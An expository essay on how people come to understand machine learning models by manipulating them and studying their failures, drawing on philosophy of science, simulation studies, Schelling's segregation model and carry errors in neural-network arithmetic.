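# Understanding a machine learning model by manipulating it and studying its failures

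## What does it mean to understand a model and to know its domain of validity?

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. People learn about a model partly by manipulation, which means deliberately changing its inputs, settings or internal parts to see how its behaviour changes. They pay special attention to its failures. Philosophers of science first examined this practice in scientific models and computer simulations. They asked what kind of understanding it gives, and how far that understanding helps people judge where a model can be trusted.

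### Models, targets and neural networks

Many scientific models represent a selected part of the world, which philosophers call the model's target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of a ship built at a hundredth of its real size, which engineers use to study the water resistance that the full-sized ship will meet. They cannot simply multiply the small ship's resistance by a hundred, because the two resistances are related in a complicated, nonlinear way. An accurate measurement of the model can therefore still lead to a wrong conclusion about the target.

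A neural network is a model made of many small calculating units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result, called the neuron's activation for that input, goes to neurons in the next layer.

One neuron is enough for an illustration, with invented numbers throughout. A driver lives at one end of a long road and wants to predict how many minutes a trip along it will take. The neuron computes

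t = 2d + 5r + 1,

where d is the distance in kilometres and r is 1 in the rush hour and 0 at other times. The weights are 2 and 5, the constant is 1, and the fixed function leaves positive sums as they are. For a trip of 15 km in the rush hour the prediction is 36 minutes. The target is the real driving time on that road.

Developers use an algorithm to set a neural network's weights rather than choosing them by hand. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers collect training data, in the simplest case inputs paired with the right answers. They choose a loss function, which measures how far a prediction is from the right answer, commonly as the squared difference. The algorithm then starts from some initial weights and changes them step by step to lower the average loss on the training data. Most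 such algorithms are forms of gradient descent: they calculate whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and adjust it accordingly. Finally, the developers test the network on held-out data, which are examples from the same source that were not used in training. They usually accept the network for use if it does well; otherwise they change the set-up, for instance the number of neurons, and train again. The models that now write text and make pictures are based on deep learning, which according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses large amounts of computation to extract complex relationships from very large training datasets.

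The driver in the illustration has a log of trips to places between 2 and 20 km away, trains the model on most of them and keeps the rest for testing. A good test score is evidence that the model will work on similar trips, but much weaker evidence that it will work on any others. Researchers call inputs in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution when they differ from it systematically.

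### Why a network can be opaque when every weight is known

Anyone can follow the driver's formula from input to output, but this ease disappears as models grow. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define the network, but after training it consists of millions of weights. Its developers can read every weight and compute every activation, yet Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who could explain how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing at the weights and the elementary operations. They attributed this to a lack of compressibility. Noughts and crosses allows 255,168 different games, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. No one has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and a network that plays it well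 has to contain the complexity of the game in its weights. Lillicrap and Kording left open the possibility that somebody might one day find a compact description of such networks.

Philosophers call a model epistemically opaque when a person cannot follow or survey its steps from input to output. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gave the definition that most later debate starts from. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which carry out so many calculations so quickly that no person or group could go through them all.

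Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds the phrase "epistemically relevant elements" too unclear to define opacity. If the elements are large, such as the state of a simulated climate at the end of each simulated year, there are few of them and a scientist may well know them all. If they are as small as single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart also considers a definition from the philosophers Durán and Formanek, in which a process is opaque when nobody can check its correctness by hand, but finds it too narrow. Beisbart instead proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise.

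The wider definition fits neural networks better. Hardly anyone doubts the computer's arithmetic, and someone who spent a lifetime checking it for one classification would still not know why the answer was "cat". *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) locates the problem in the link to the target, arguing that the mathematical expression is precise but in general has no intelligible interpretation in terms of the thing that the network models. The driver's weight of 5 has such an interpretation, since it is the rush-hour delay, but a weight picked at random from a large image network usually does not.

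Accounts differ on whether training is opaque too. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) treats only the finished network as opaque and training as transparent, since students in a first course write the algorithm themselves. Stein and Raidl distinguish prediction opacity, which is ignorance of which real-world patterns the finished network encodes, from learning opacity, which is a lack of understanding of how the weights develop during training. They attribute learning opacity to the sensitivity of training to the initial weights and the data, and to feedback in the step-by-step updating. The two positions are compatible, because a person can know the rule for changing the weights perfectly and still be unable to predict the result of applying it a million times.

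### Understanding of a model and understanding with it

How much a model's opacity matters depends on what understanding is. In *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski identify understanding with an ability: a person understands something to the extent that they can correctly answer what-if questions about it, that is, questions about what would happen if a specified thing were different. They distinguish understanding of a model, which is the ability to say correctly how the model would behave if something about it or its input were different, from understanding with a model, which is the ability to use the model to answer what-if questions about its target, the thing it represents.

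The driver fully understands the formula and knows that starting the trip after the rush hour lowers the prediction by five minutes, whatever the distance. Suppose, though, that there is a school 9 km down the road and that cars queue at its gate every morning. A real trip to the school takes 35 minutes in the rush hour and 19 minutes later on, so starting later saves 16 minutes rather than five. The driver's arithmetic correctly describes how the formula behaves but gives the wrong answer about the road.

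Kuorikoski and Ylikoski warn that people easily mistake skill in handling a model for knowledge of the thing it models. They think understanding a model is necessary for understanding anything with it, but never sufficient, because applying the model also takes background knowledge that it does not contain, which in the example is the knowledge that there is a school.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan disputes the claim of necessity for machine learning. She holds that a machine learning model can yield understanding of its target even if nobody understands the model better than people do now. Jebeile, Lam and Räz (2020), in *Understanding Climate Change with Statistical Downscaling and Machine Learning*, disagree. They argue that manipulating a model can reveal how stable its output is under small changes of input, and that when the output is unstable, the user needs to know whether the instability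 is a feature of the target or an artefact of the model. This is a good reason to think that understanding a model better helps, but it does not establish that a user who lacks this understanding can learn nothing about the target.

### Three routes to understanding a model

Someone faced with an opaque network can begin by leaving it closed. Behavioural probing means learning about a model from its outputs on chosen inputs, without looking inside. It is the plainest form of manipulation and a black-box method, one that uses only inputs and outputs. The driver would feed in one distance after another, with the rush hour switched on and off, and note what happens to the prediction. (Researchers also use the word "probe" for a small classifier that they train on a network's activations. That is a different thing, a trained probe, and it requires access to the inside.)

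A mechanistic explanation describes how a model's parts, their activities and their organisation produce its behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) reviews mechanistic interpretability, the research that seeks such explanations for neural networks, and defines it as the study of a network's inner computations with the aim of translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Chris Olah has compared the work to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. Some of this research only observes the network, by recording activations or visualising the weights. Some relies on internal intervention, in which researchers set or alter a value inside the network while it runs and observe the effect. Methods that use the internals as well as inputs and outputs are called white-box methods. An internal intervention is a kind of manipulation, so this route overlaps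 with the previous one, but a successful intervention is not enough to establish a mechanism.

A formal explanation is a derivation or proof that a model must behave in a certain way under stated assumptions. In the driver's formula, the weight on distance is positive, so the predicted time rises with distance at every distance, including untested ones. Probing the formula at a hundred distances would make this conclusion likely but would not prove it. However, the proof is only about the formula, so it does not show that the predictions are accurate, for example when the road is closed.

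### The domain of validity

Simulation engineers have long considered a model valid for a set of conditions if its accuracy under those conditions is within the range its intended purpose requires (Sargent, 2015, *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*). The developers should specify that range before they start building the model, or very soon after. A model may be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another, and a model that serves several purposes needs a separate check for each.

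The domain of validity of a model is, accordingly, the set of conditions under which the model is accurate enough for a stated purpose. If f(x) is the model's output under conditions x, y(x) the true value in the target, and ε the largest error that the purpose can bear, the domain contains the conditions for which

|f(x) − y(x)| ≤ ε.

The formula should require the model's usual error under given conditions to stay within ε, because a single accurate output may be luck. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, distinguishes a model's success on one occasion from its adequacy for a type of use, which requires that anyone using it that way is very likely to achieve the purpose. Her example is a model of storm surge, the local rise of the sea when a hurricane is near, used to predict whether the water at particular places on the coast will pass a hazardous level within 48 hours. The type of use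 includes the forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, the method they follow, and a climate like today's. If any of these changes, earlier successes may no longer be good evidence that the model is adequate.

None of this refers to the training data. The domain of validity can extend beyond the range of the training data, and it can also exclude parts of that range. The driver's log, again with invented numbers, covers trips of 2 to 20 km. The model is used to tell the family when to expect the car, and an error of five minutes is acceptable. The actual times in the table are typical for each kind of trip.

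| Trip | Within the range of the training data? | Predicted (min) | Actual (min) | Within five minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 km, rush hour | yes | 36 | 38 | yes |
| 9 km, rush hour (the school) | yes | 24 | 35 | no |
| 24 km, midday | no | 49 | 51 | yes |
| 60 km, midday | no | 121 | 75 | no |

The school lies well inside the range, but the log contains so few morning trips there that they barely affected the weights. The formula is as transparent as a model can be, but nobody could learn about the school by reading it. The formula still works at 24 km because the road is the same as before, but not at 60 km, where the road has become a motorway. The domain of validity also depends on how much error the driver can accept. If the driver only wants a rough plan for the day and can accept an error of fifteen minutes, the school trip falls inside the domain, though neither the formula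 nor the road has changed. If the driver has a train to catch and can accept an error of only one minute, even the trips of 15 and 24 km fall outside it.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, describe the same mismatch in image recognition. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly. This is its domain of validity, judged one input at a time, for a purpose that tolerates no error. They tested a network that sorts small photographs into classes such as cat, ship and truck. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the original photographs and fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as they brightened the photographs more. Yet the network still recognised one of the cats at the strongest setting, and it misclassified a frog in an unaltered photograph. A safety monitor that rejects every unfamiliar input would have discarded the correct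 answer about the cat and accepted the wrong one about the frog.

The experiment also shows how vague the term "out-of-distribution" is. Guérin and colleagues ask whether photographs at the mildest brightening, where four in five answers are still correct, should already count, and they find no principled place to draw the line. For distances on a road, we can at least say that 24 lies outside the interval from 2 to 20. But photographs have thousands of dimensions, and even ordinary test pictures almost never fall between the training pictures in the geometric sense. Strictly speaking, then, only the training data are certain to be in-distribution.

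When an automatic detector flags an input as out-of-distribution, that is at best indirect evidence that the input comes from a different source than the training data, and it does not establish whether the model's output is accurate enough for the purpose. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, examined a popular family of detectors and found that some equate being out-of-distribution with high uncertainty in the network's prediction, and others with a large distance from the training data in the network's internal features. But a prediction can also be uncertain because a photograph is ambiguous, even if it comes from the same source as the training data.

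Models built from physical laws have the same kind of limits. Jebeile and colleagues mention models of fluid flow that treat the fluid as a continuous substance. This assumption works well for water in a pipe but fails for a gas so thin that its molecules rarely collide. Users who did not help build the program may not know about the assumption, and the program runs and produces similar-looking numbers whether or not it holds, just as the driver's formula gives 36 minutes for the 15 km trip and 121 minutes for the motorway trip.

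## How does changing a model and watching the result produce understanding?

The driver with the travel-time formula can tell, without calculating anything, that a longer trip will get a longer prediction and that rush hour will add a delay. Physicists have long taken this kind of foresight as a mark of understanding. Richard Feynman said so in his lectures on physics, crediting Paul Dirac, and *Surprised by a Nanowire* (Lenhard, 2005) treats the remark as the classic statement of the view that understanding is insight. On this view, people understand an equation if they can work out the character of its solution "without actually solving it". In a passage reproduced on the site Quotewise, Feynman observes that real situations are often too complicated to analyse by solving the equations directly, but that a physicist with some feel for the solution can still get a good idea of how the system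 will behave. Ideas such as field lines and electrical resistance help with this.

De Regt and Dieks (2005), in *A contextual approach to scientific understanding*, turned this thought into a general criterion for theories. A theory is intelligible for scientists in a given context if they can recognise its qualitatively characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations". This wording comes from Kareem Khalifa's review of de Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The theory that a gas consists of moving molecules meets this criterion. If someone heats a gas in a sealed box, the molecules speed up, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure must rise. We can see this without a formula, which we would need only to calculate the new pressure. Similarly, a model is intelligible to the extent that its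 user can anticipate its qualitative behaviour.

The words "in a given context" matter, because one generation of scientists may be able to foresee things with a theory that another cannot. Lord Kelvin thought that the test of understanding a subject in physics was whether one could make a mechanical model of it. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner, in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding*, compare this with a later dispute over quantum theory. Erwin Schrödinger complained that nobody could visualise the rival theory of matrix mechanics, while Werner Heisenberg held that such theories could still provide understanding. They conclude that understanding relates three things: an explanation, the phenomenon it explains, and a person. Carl Hempel, the most influential theorist of explanation in the mid-twentieth century, had excluded understanding from the philosophy of science because it varies from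 person to person, which he thought made it a matter of psychology.

De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, argues that the crucial condition for understanding a phenomenon is an intelligible theory, which need not be true. De Regt's book adds that the explanation must fit the evidence and be consistent. Khalifa objects that a just-so story, made up afterward to fit what happened, seems able to meet all these conditions without giving anybody understanding.

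### Simulations that surprised the people who ran them

Lenhard's examples come from Uzi Landman, a physicist at Georgia Tech. In 1990 Landman and co-workers published a simulation of a nickel tip approaching a sheet of gold. They used molecular dynamics, in which a program calculates the forces on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance accordingly, and repeats this many times. As the tip neared the sheet, gold atoms jumped across to it. The researchers then drew the tip back, and a gold wire about a nanometre thick formed between the tip and the sheet. Landman said afterwards that the result amazed them because "gold is not supposed to do this". The program contained only well-known physical laws, but people who knew those laws had not foreseen the wire. Experiments with an atomic force microscope confirmed the result some years later.

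Landman made fuller use of manipulation in a 2002 study of lubricants. The study simulated two surfaces sliding past each other with a lubricant of long-chain molecules between them. In a gap only nanometres wide, the molecules formed ordered layers and behaved more like a soft solid than a fluid, which raised the friction. The researchers then varied the surfaces' motion so that the gap oscillated slightly. Molecules left the gap, others moved in from outside, the layers lost their order and the friction fell. Landman commented that nobody could have worked out how such thin films behave by extrapolating from larger amounts of the same fluid.

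Someone may know the laws that govern a system and still be unable to tell how it will behave, because the equations are too hard to solve. Lenhard, who also credits this point to Dirac, calls the obstacle a "complexity barrier". Feynman's kind of insight is then unavailable, but researchers can still run the simulation, look at the result on a screen, change a parameter and run it again. They gradually learn which changes matter and how to produce the behaviour they want. Lenhard calls this "understanding by control". It is pragmatic, because its test is whether people can use it to intervene and build things, and it is possible even when the model remains epistemically opaque.

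Lenhard also argues that scientists already use the word "understanding" this way. Density functional theory, a method for calculating the properties of molecules, replaces the many interacting electrons with their average density. Its central equation is valid in principle, but in most cases nobody can determine one of its terms exactly. The method became useful for a wide range of problems only after programmers began adjusting parameters by numerical experiment. In 1998 Walter Kohn, who had developed the theory, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with John Pople, who had written the programs. A workshop report for the US Department of Energy presented the method as a prime example of the "quantitative understanding" that nanoscience needs.

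Lenhard takes his definition of epistemic opacity from Humphreys, who had drawn the opposite conclusion. People understand how a traditional model gets from input to output by breaking the process into steps that they can accept both separately and together. Humphreys thinks that simulations do not allow this, so opacity can reduce understanding. Lenhard replies that simulation programs are highly modular, but concedes that researchers do not accept them module by module. They adjust the parameters together until the nickel tip and the gold surface interact in a reasonable way, and then accept the model as a whole.

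The contrast between Feynman and Lenhard may be less sharp than it looks. In an interview with the magazine *Omni*, quoted in the 2011 mailing-list discussion *What comes first, the equation or the explanation?*, Feynman suggested that Dirac had perhaps exaggerated, and that people may need the experience of solving equations before they understand. Landman's runs could be experience of that kind, and they also produce an ability to anticipate. But this ability probably extends to fewer cases. Someone who knows why a hot gas presses harder on its box can say what will happen in a box of any shape. A series of runs showing that oscillation lowers friction lets a researcher expect the same at similar settings, but gives them much less to go on for a different molecule or a much wider gap.

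Being able to control a simulated lubricant also doesn't guarantee control over a real one. Lenhard admits that validity becomes a major problem on this account, and compares simulations with the animals used in medical research, whose workings are also partly opaque. Researchers learn a lot from animal experiments, but they run clinical trials before they treat patients. Similarly, aircraft designers rely on simulations and then test a prototype. The nanowire passed a check of this kind, but the friction that Landman lowered in the lubricant study was simulated.

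### What-if questions on a checkerboard

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski argue that it does not matter how someone came to anticipate a model's behaviour, as long as they answer what-if questions correctly. Their account starts from the idea that some things depend on others whether or not anybody knows it. To explain something is to say what made the difference between what happened and some alternative, so "Why is this city segregated?" is incomplete without "rather than mixed". A person who knows what made the difference can also say what would have happened otherwise and how to bring about a change.

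What-if questions can also be used to measure understanding. The more of them a person can answer correctly, and the more precisely, the more the person understands, although Kuorikoski and Ylikoski add that some questions matter more than others for theory or practice. Anyone can check the answers, just as an examiner can test students' understanding without looking into their minds. Feeling that one understands something is not the same as understanding it, and is an unreliable sign of it.

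People can keep only a few things in mind at once and reason only one step at a time, so they hand over part of the work to a diagram, a set of equations or a computer. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's most unusual claim is that the modeller and the model then form a single reasoning system, and that the understanding belongs to this system.

Their main example is a model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. The city is a checkerboard, and two kinds of agents, A and B, occupy most of its squares. An agent who is unhappy with the mix of neighbours moves to a random vacant square, and the moves continue until everyone is content. If all the agents want to be in the majority, the board obviously ends up segregated. Schelling asked whether segregation could also arise among agents who do not want it.

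Suppose agents move when fewer than a third of their neighbours are of their own kind. One A has eight neighbours, three of them A and five B. Three in eight is more than a third, so this agent stays. Then one of the three A neighbours moves away and its square stays empty. The agent now has two A neighbours out of seven, which is less than a third, so it moves too. An arrival can also make an agent leave. Elsewhere, a B has two B neighbours, four A neighbours and two vacant squares beside it. Exactly a third of its neighbours are B, so it stays. When an A moves into one of the vacant squares, the share falls to two in seven and this B leaves. With a threshold of a quarter, neither agent would have moved.

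It is easy to follow two moves like these, but practically impossible to follow hundreds of them in one's head, when each changes the surroundings of several other agents. The program can do it, and researchers have used such programs to vary Schelling's assumptions for more than forty years. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski report what they found:

| Assumption about the agents or the board | Does the board become segregated? |
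|---|---|
| Agents want to be in the majority | Yes |
| Agents only want to avoid being in a small minority, for example less than a third | Yes |
| Larger or smaller neighbourhoods, more or fewer vacant homes | Yes, in most cases |
| A different neighbourhood structure | Not always |
| A different probability of random errors | Not always |
| A different type of preference function, the rule that turns the mix of neighbours into a degree of contentment | Not always |

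How fast the board becomes segregated, and what pattern the segregation takes, vary much more than the fact that it happens.

Varying a model's assumptions helps separate results that come from the supposed cause from results that come from how the model is built. Schelling, for example, represented a city as a checkerboard because that made the model easy to work with. If a result disappears when the modeller replaces one such simplification with another, it is probably an artefact. If it survives, it may be due to the assumption being studied, which here is the agents' mild wish not to be isolated. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski therefore recommend judging a whole family of models together rather than any single one. They also value the changes that make segregation disappear, because each one lets the modeller answer another what-if question, and some may correspond to real differences between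 cities.

All of this is understanding of the checkerboard model, which leaves out differences in income, discrimination by lenders and estate agents, and the location of jobs, all known causes of segregation. The surviving result therefore shows how a city could become segregated without anyone wanting it, but not that Chicago or Detroit became segregated that way. A sociologist can use the model to learn that some factor affects the speed or likelihood of segregation, but not by how much. A more realistic model would not necessarily be better, since each added detail would make it harder to manipulate and harder to see which details mattered.

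Kuorikoski and Ylikoski propose to measure how much a model contributes by comparing the what-if questions that scientists can answer correctly with and without it. But if we count the modeller and the model as one, somebody who types settings into an unfamiliar program and reads off the results seems to understand a great deal. They answer that understanding a model takes more than getting results from it, because the user must also be able to adapt it to new situations, anticipate which ingredients will fit together and judge which parts matter most when applying it. Somebody who merely runs a ready-made simulation cannot say what would happen if part of it were different, or where it properly applies.

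### What counts as an intervention

A change of settings answers a what-if question only if nothing else relevant changes along with it. The usual standard comes from the philosopher James Woodward, whose book *Making Things Happen* (2003) set out the interventionist theory of explanation. As Siegel, in *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility*, summarises the theory, if X explains Y, then ideal interventions on X will change Y in predictable ways, given the right background conditions. Woodward defines an intervention by four conditions. Suppose that a modeller wants to know how the threshold affects segregation on the checkerboard. The modeller's action is an intervention on the threshold with respect to segregation if

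1. it causes the threshold to take a certain value;
2. it overrides everything else that could set the threshold, so if the program has a rule by which agents grow more tolerant over time, the action must switch that rule off;
3. it affects segregation only by way of the threshold, which would not be so if the modeller loaded a new version of the program that had a lower threshold and also more vacant squares;
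4. it is statistically independent of any other cause of segregation that does not work through the threshold, which would not be so if the modeller tried low thresholds only on boards that were well mixed to begin with.

A programmer can usually meet all four conditions by editing a single line and starting from the same boards as before. They are very hard to meet in a real city. When residents become more tolerant, incomes, newcomers and housing policy are often changing too, so a sociologist who compares the city before and after cannot easily tell which change mattered. This difference is much of the appeal of experimenting on models. To apply a conclusion to the city, though, the sociologist has to assume that tolerance has a similar effect there.

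The definition does not require the person who intervenes to know what happens between the cause and the effect. Someone can satisfy all four conditions without knowing how the model works internally, so the theory suits opaque models well. Woodward also asks how wide a range of interventions a relationship holds under, which bears on where a model is valid.

### Skills and abilities

People can also hit on a successful change by luck. A user who turns the dials of the lubricant simulation at random may reach low friction without being able to do it again under other conditions. Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, wants to exclude such cases. Stuart counts Lenhard among the philosophers who identify pragmatic understanding with abilities, and thinks this standard is too low. Most people can see what is in front of them, but they did nothing to acquire the ability,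 and someone with perfect eyesight does not understand more than someone whose eyesight is slightly worse. Radiologists, by contrast, learn to find tumours in X-rays through practice, direct their attention deliberately as they do it, and can teach it to others. Stuart, following the philosopher Carlotta Pavese, calls this a skill.

Stuart defines pragmatic understanding of a system as having the skills to manipulate it, or its parts, robustly and successfully in pursuit of one's goals, and deserving credit for having gained those skills. People's understanding grows with their skills, as they succeed more often, get better results and cope with more changes in the surroundings. What they understand is the system's affordance space, Stuart's term for the range of things they can see how to do with it. A researcher who understands the lubricant simulation in this sense could lower the friction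 when using other molecules or gap widths, and would also know how to raise it.

John Bengson, who gave pragmatic understanding its name, sets a higher standard for it: an intellectual grasp of a method, including how each step leads to the next. Stuart replies that this grasp often comes after the skill. Luana Poliseli studied ecologists for four years and found that they often developed skills before anyone had made the corresponding methods explicit, and Stuart thinks it would be wrong to deny that they had understanding in the meantime. This seems right for models too, since people who experiment with a new kind of model can hardly begin with a finished method.

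The requirement of credit is harder to justify. Stuart includes it because understanding should be an achievement. But two researchers could anticipate a simulation's behavior equally well in equally varied conditions, one after years of effort and the other thanks to a natural gift. The first may deserve more praise, but a colleague who wanted to know what the simulation would do next could rely on either, because their skills are equally robust.

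The requirement also leads Stuart to deny that current or near-future AI systems can have pragmatic understanding, on the grounds that they are neither aware of what they are doing nor in control of it. Stuart acknowledges that this is contentious. People can still use such systems as tools or collaborators to increase their own skills. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski instead count the model as part of what understands, but both sides accept that a person can often do more with a good model than alone.

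### Is control anything more than prediction?

A critic can grant that Landman knows how to lower the friction and still deny that this is understanding. On this view, knowing that oscillation lowers friction allows prediction, but understanding requires being able to say why it does. Lenhard expects this objection and agrees that explanations from theory are better, but argues that they may be out of reach for much of nanoscience, where theory "is often silent or only whispers".

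A stronger reply is that control requires more than prediction. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one. Someone who has only watched barometers may forecast the weather very well and still be wrong about how moving the needle would affect it. Someone who can control an outcome has to know what it depends on, and Kuorikoski and Ylikoski regard this knowledge as the difference between explaining and merely describing. Peter Lipton, whose essay de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner introduce, goes further and argues that people can gain understanding without an explanation. He gives causal information as one example of what understanding consists in, and people can get it by observing, experimenting and manipulating.

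The lubricant simulation gave at least the beginning of an explanation, since it showed that the molecules formed layers and that the oscillation broke them up. The nanowire is closer to the control without a reason that the critic has in mind, because Lenhard says its connection with the fundamental equation of quantum theory remains opaque.

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski address another worry, that a completely wrong model might lead to correct what-if answers by accident and so count as a source of understanding. They reply that this is impossible by definition. In their view, a model represents something exactly to the extent that people can use it to draw correct conclusions about it, so a model that gives correct answers about what depends on what cannot be completely wrong. In a footnote they admit that a badly founded model could in principle give reliable answers by accident, but they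 know of no actual case. The reply may settle what representation is, but it is of little use to someone with a new model, who does not yet know which of its answers are correct. The driver, for example, could not have used the definition to find out that the formula was right about many trips but wrong about the school.

Siegel makes the most direct argument against the link between what-if answers and understanding, while accepting Woodward's theory of explanation. In a story by the philosopher David Lewis, Lewis writes a recommendation letter for X, who gets a job because of it, meets a partner there, and eventually has grandchildren who would not have existed without the letter. Siegel compares three ways of telling this story to someone who knows nothing else about it. The first says only that the letter caused the grandchildren to exist. The second says that the letter got X a job at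 Cornell, that X met a partner while teaching there, and that they had children who had children of their own. The third repeats the first and adds that Lewis was impressed by X's dissertation and posted the letter to Cornell, and that a member of the hiring committee admired Lewis's work.

All three versions identify a cause, so all three explain by Woodward's standard. Siegel holds that the version with the dissertation and the hiring committee answers as many what-if questions as the one about the job and the partner. If someone had stolen the letter from the mail truck, for example, the grandchildren would not have been born. Yet only the version about the job and the partner makes clear how a letter could lead to grandchildren. The versions don't differ in stability either, because all three describe the same fragile chain of events. Siegel concludes that explaining something is necessary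 for understanding it but not sufficient. To understand, a person must also see how each part of the explanation bears on the outcome, the way a reader sees how a story's events lead to its ending. Siegel thinks descriptions of mechanisms are often good at producing this state of mind. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* also treats the move from having an explanation to understanding as a separate cognitive achievement.

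The example shows that counting what-if answers is not enough. But Kuorikoski and Ylikoski never relied on the count alone, and they can point out that the two longer versions answer different questions. Somebody who knows about the job and the partner can say what would have happened if X had been hired but had left before meeting anyone. The version with the dissertation and the committee doesn't make this possible, because it leaves out everything between the hiring and the grandchildren.

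Much of what people learn by changing a model's inputs resembles the bare claim about the letter. They learn that a certain change to the input changes the output, but not what happens in between. If they later learn the intermediate steps, they may be able to say what would happen if one of those steps failed, and a test of their what-if answers would show the improvement. If learning the steps only made the process feel easier to follow, and they could answer no further what-if questions correctly, Siegel might still say they understood it better, but they would be no better at predicting what the model will do.

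## What does a failure reveal that a success does not?

Many procedures produce the same correct answers, so a correct answer does little to show which one a model follows. An error usually shows more, because procedures that work equally well on ordinary cases tend to fail on different unusual ones. Someone who has identified the procedure can predict what the model would do on inputs that nobody has tried.

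### Two ways to add

Suppose developers want to know how their network adds three-digit numbers. It may follow the carrying rule taught in school, adding each column from the right and carrying 1 to the next column whenever the total is 10 or more. Or it may rely on memorised patterns that cover only two neighbouring columns. A network that relies on these patterns finds the hundreds digit of the answer by adding the two hundreds digits, plus 1 if the two tens digits add up to at least 10.

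The rule and the patterns both give 771 for 352 + 419, but they give different answers for 356 + 447. By the rule, 6 + 7 makes 13, so a 1 carries to the tens column, where 5 + 4 + 1 makes 10 and another 1 carries to the hundreds, giving 803. The patterns miss the second carry, because 5 + 4 alone is only 9, and give 703. Yet if the developers pick three-digit numbers at random, the patterns give the right answer about 91% of the time. A developer who saw that score might well conclude that the network carries properly but sometimes makes a mistake.

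Now the developers try one sum with a long carry like this. They think that a network with the carrying rule would fail with probability 0.05, and that one with memorised patterns would fail with probability 0.8, since it may happen to have memorised this very case. Beforehand they consider the rule and the patterns equally likely. If the network fails, Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

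P(patterns | failure) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.94.

A correct answer would also have been informative, raising the probability of the carrying rule to 0.83. The developers learn much less from easy sums. Suppose the rule gets 99% of them right and the patterns get 98%. Then a hundred correct easy sums in a row would raise the probability of the carrying rule only from 0.5 to 0.73, less than a single correct long carry would. A test is informative when its result is much more probable on one hypothesis than on the other. In practice, failures tend to be more informative than successes because most test questions are ones that any reasonable procedure gets right.

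The wrong answer is evidence of how the network adds. Missing one carry would produce 703 instead of the correct 803, and a network that was guessing would rarely answer 703.

Small networks trained to add have failed in this way. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), a single-layer network adding five-digit numbers could handle a simple carry but not one that cascaded through several columns, and a second network with a different random start had the same weakness. (Transformers are the type of network behind most language models.) *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) found that almost all errors in 20-digit sums occurred when there were at least three carries, two of them in a row. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) used such failures to guide training. It added more long carries to the data, and many of its 46 networks then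 exceeded 99.999% accuracy.

Language models, networks trained to predict the next word of a text, learn arithmetic in the process, and their errors give similar clues. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) searched for the smallest problems that a model gets wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, given no calculator and told to reply with only the number, correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126, but it gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. The last step of this long multiplication is adding 254 and 10,160, and forgetting the carry from the tens column gives 10,314.

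Sato also compared seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model. The smallest answered 1 × 1 with 2, and the second smallest answered 1 × 21 with 42, as if it had looked up the wrong entry in a table. A model about twenty times larger than the second got as far as 33 without an error, then answered 34 × 29 with 1,006 instead of 986, getting the last digit right. The smallest model was also more accurate with numbers that appeared more often in a large collection of web text (a correlation of 0.27), but this relationship almost disappeared in the largest (0.04). Sato concludes that the models move from memorising towards calculating as they grow. The correlations support this better than the individual errors do, since one wrong product can fit several explanations. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) covers more errors, and reports that a large proportion of the models' mistakes in addition fitted either a number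 shifted a few columns out of line or a wrong carry in a column whose total was 9 or 10, as one would expect from long addition carried out imperfectly.

### Where the reasoning comes from

Neuropsychologists have long inferred how the healthy mind works from what patients can no longer do. After a brain operation in 1953, the patient H.M. could repeat a short list of digits but could hardly form any new lasting memories. His case alone might only mean that lasting memories are harder to form, so any damage affects them first. But a later patient, K.F., could repeat only a digit or two and still learned new material normally. Together, the two cases are a double dissociation, a term Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955, and strong evidence that the two abilities rely on at least partly separate systems.

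The philosopher William Wimsatt made a related argument about scientific models in *False Models as Means to Truer Theories* (1987). Every model is false in some respect, but scientists can learn from its errors if they can trace them to particular assumptions. In the addition example, the answer 703 lets us trace the error to the hundreds column. Wimsatt had in mind models whose assumptions a scientist had chosen. A trained network doesn't come with a list of its assumptions, so its errors are often harder to trace.

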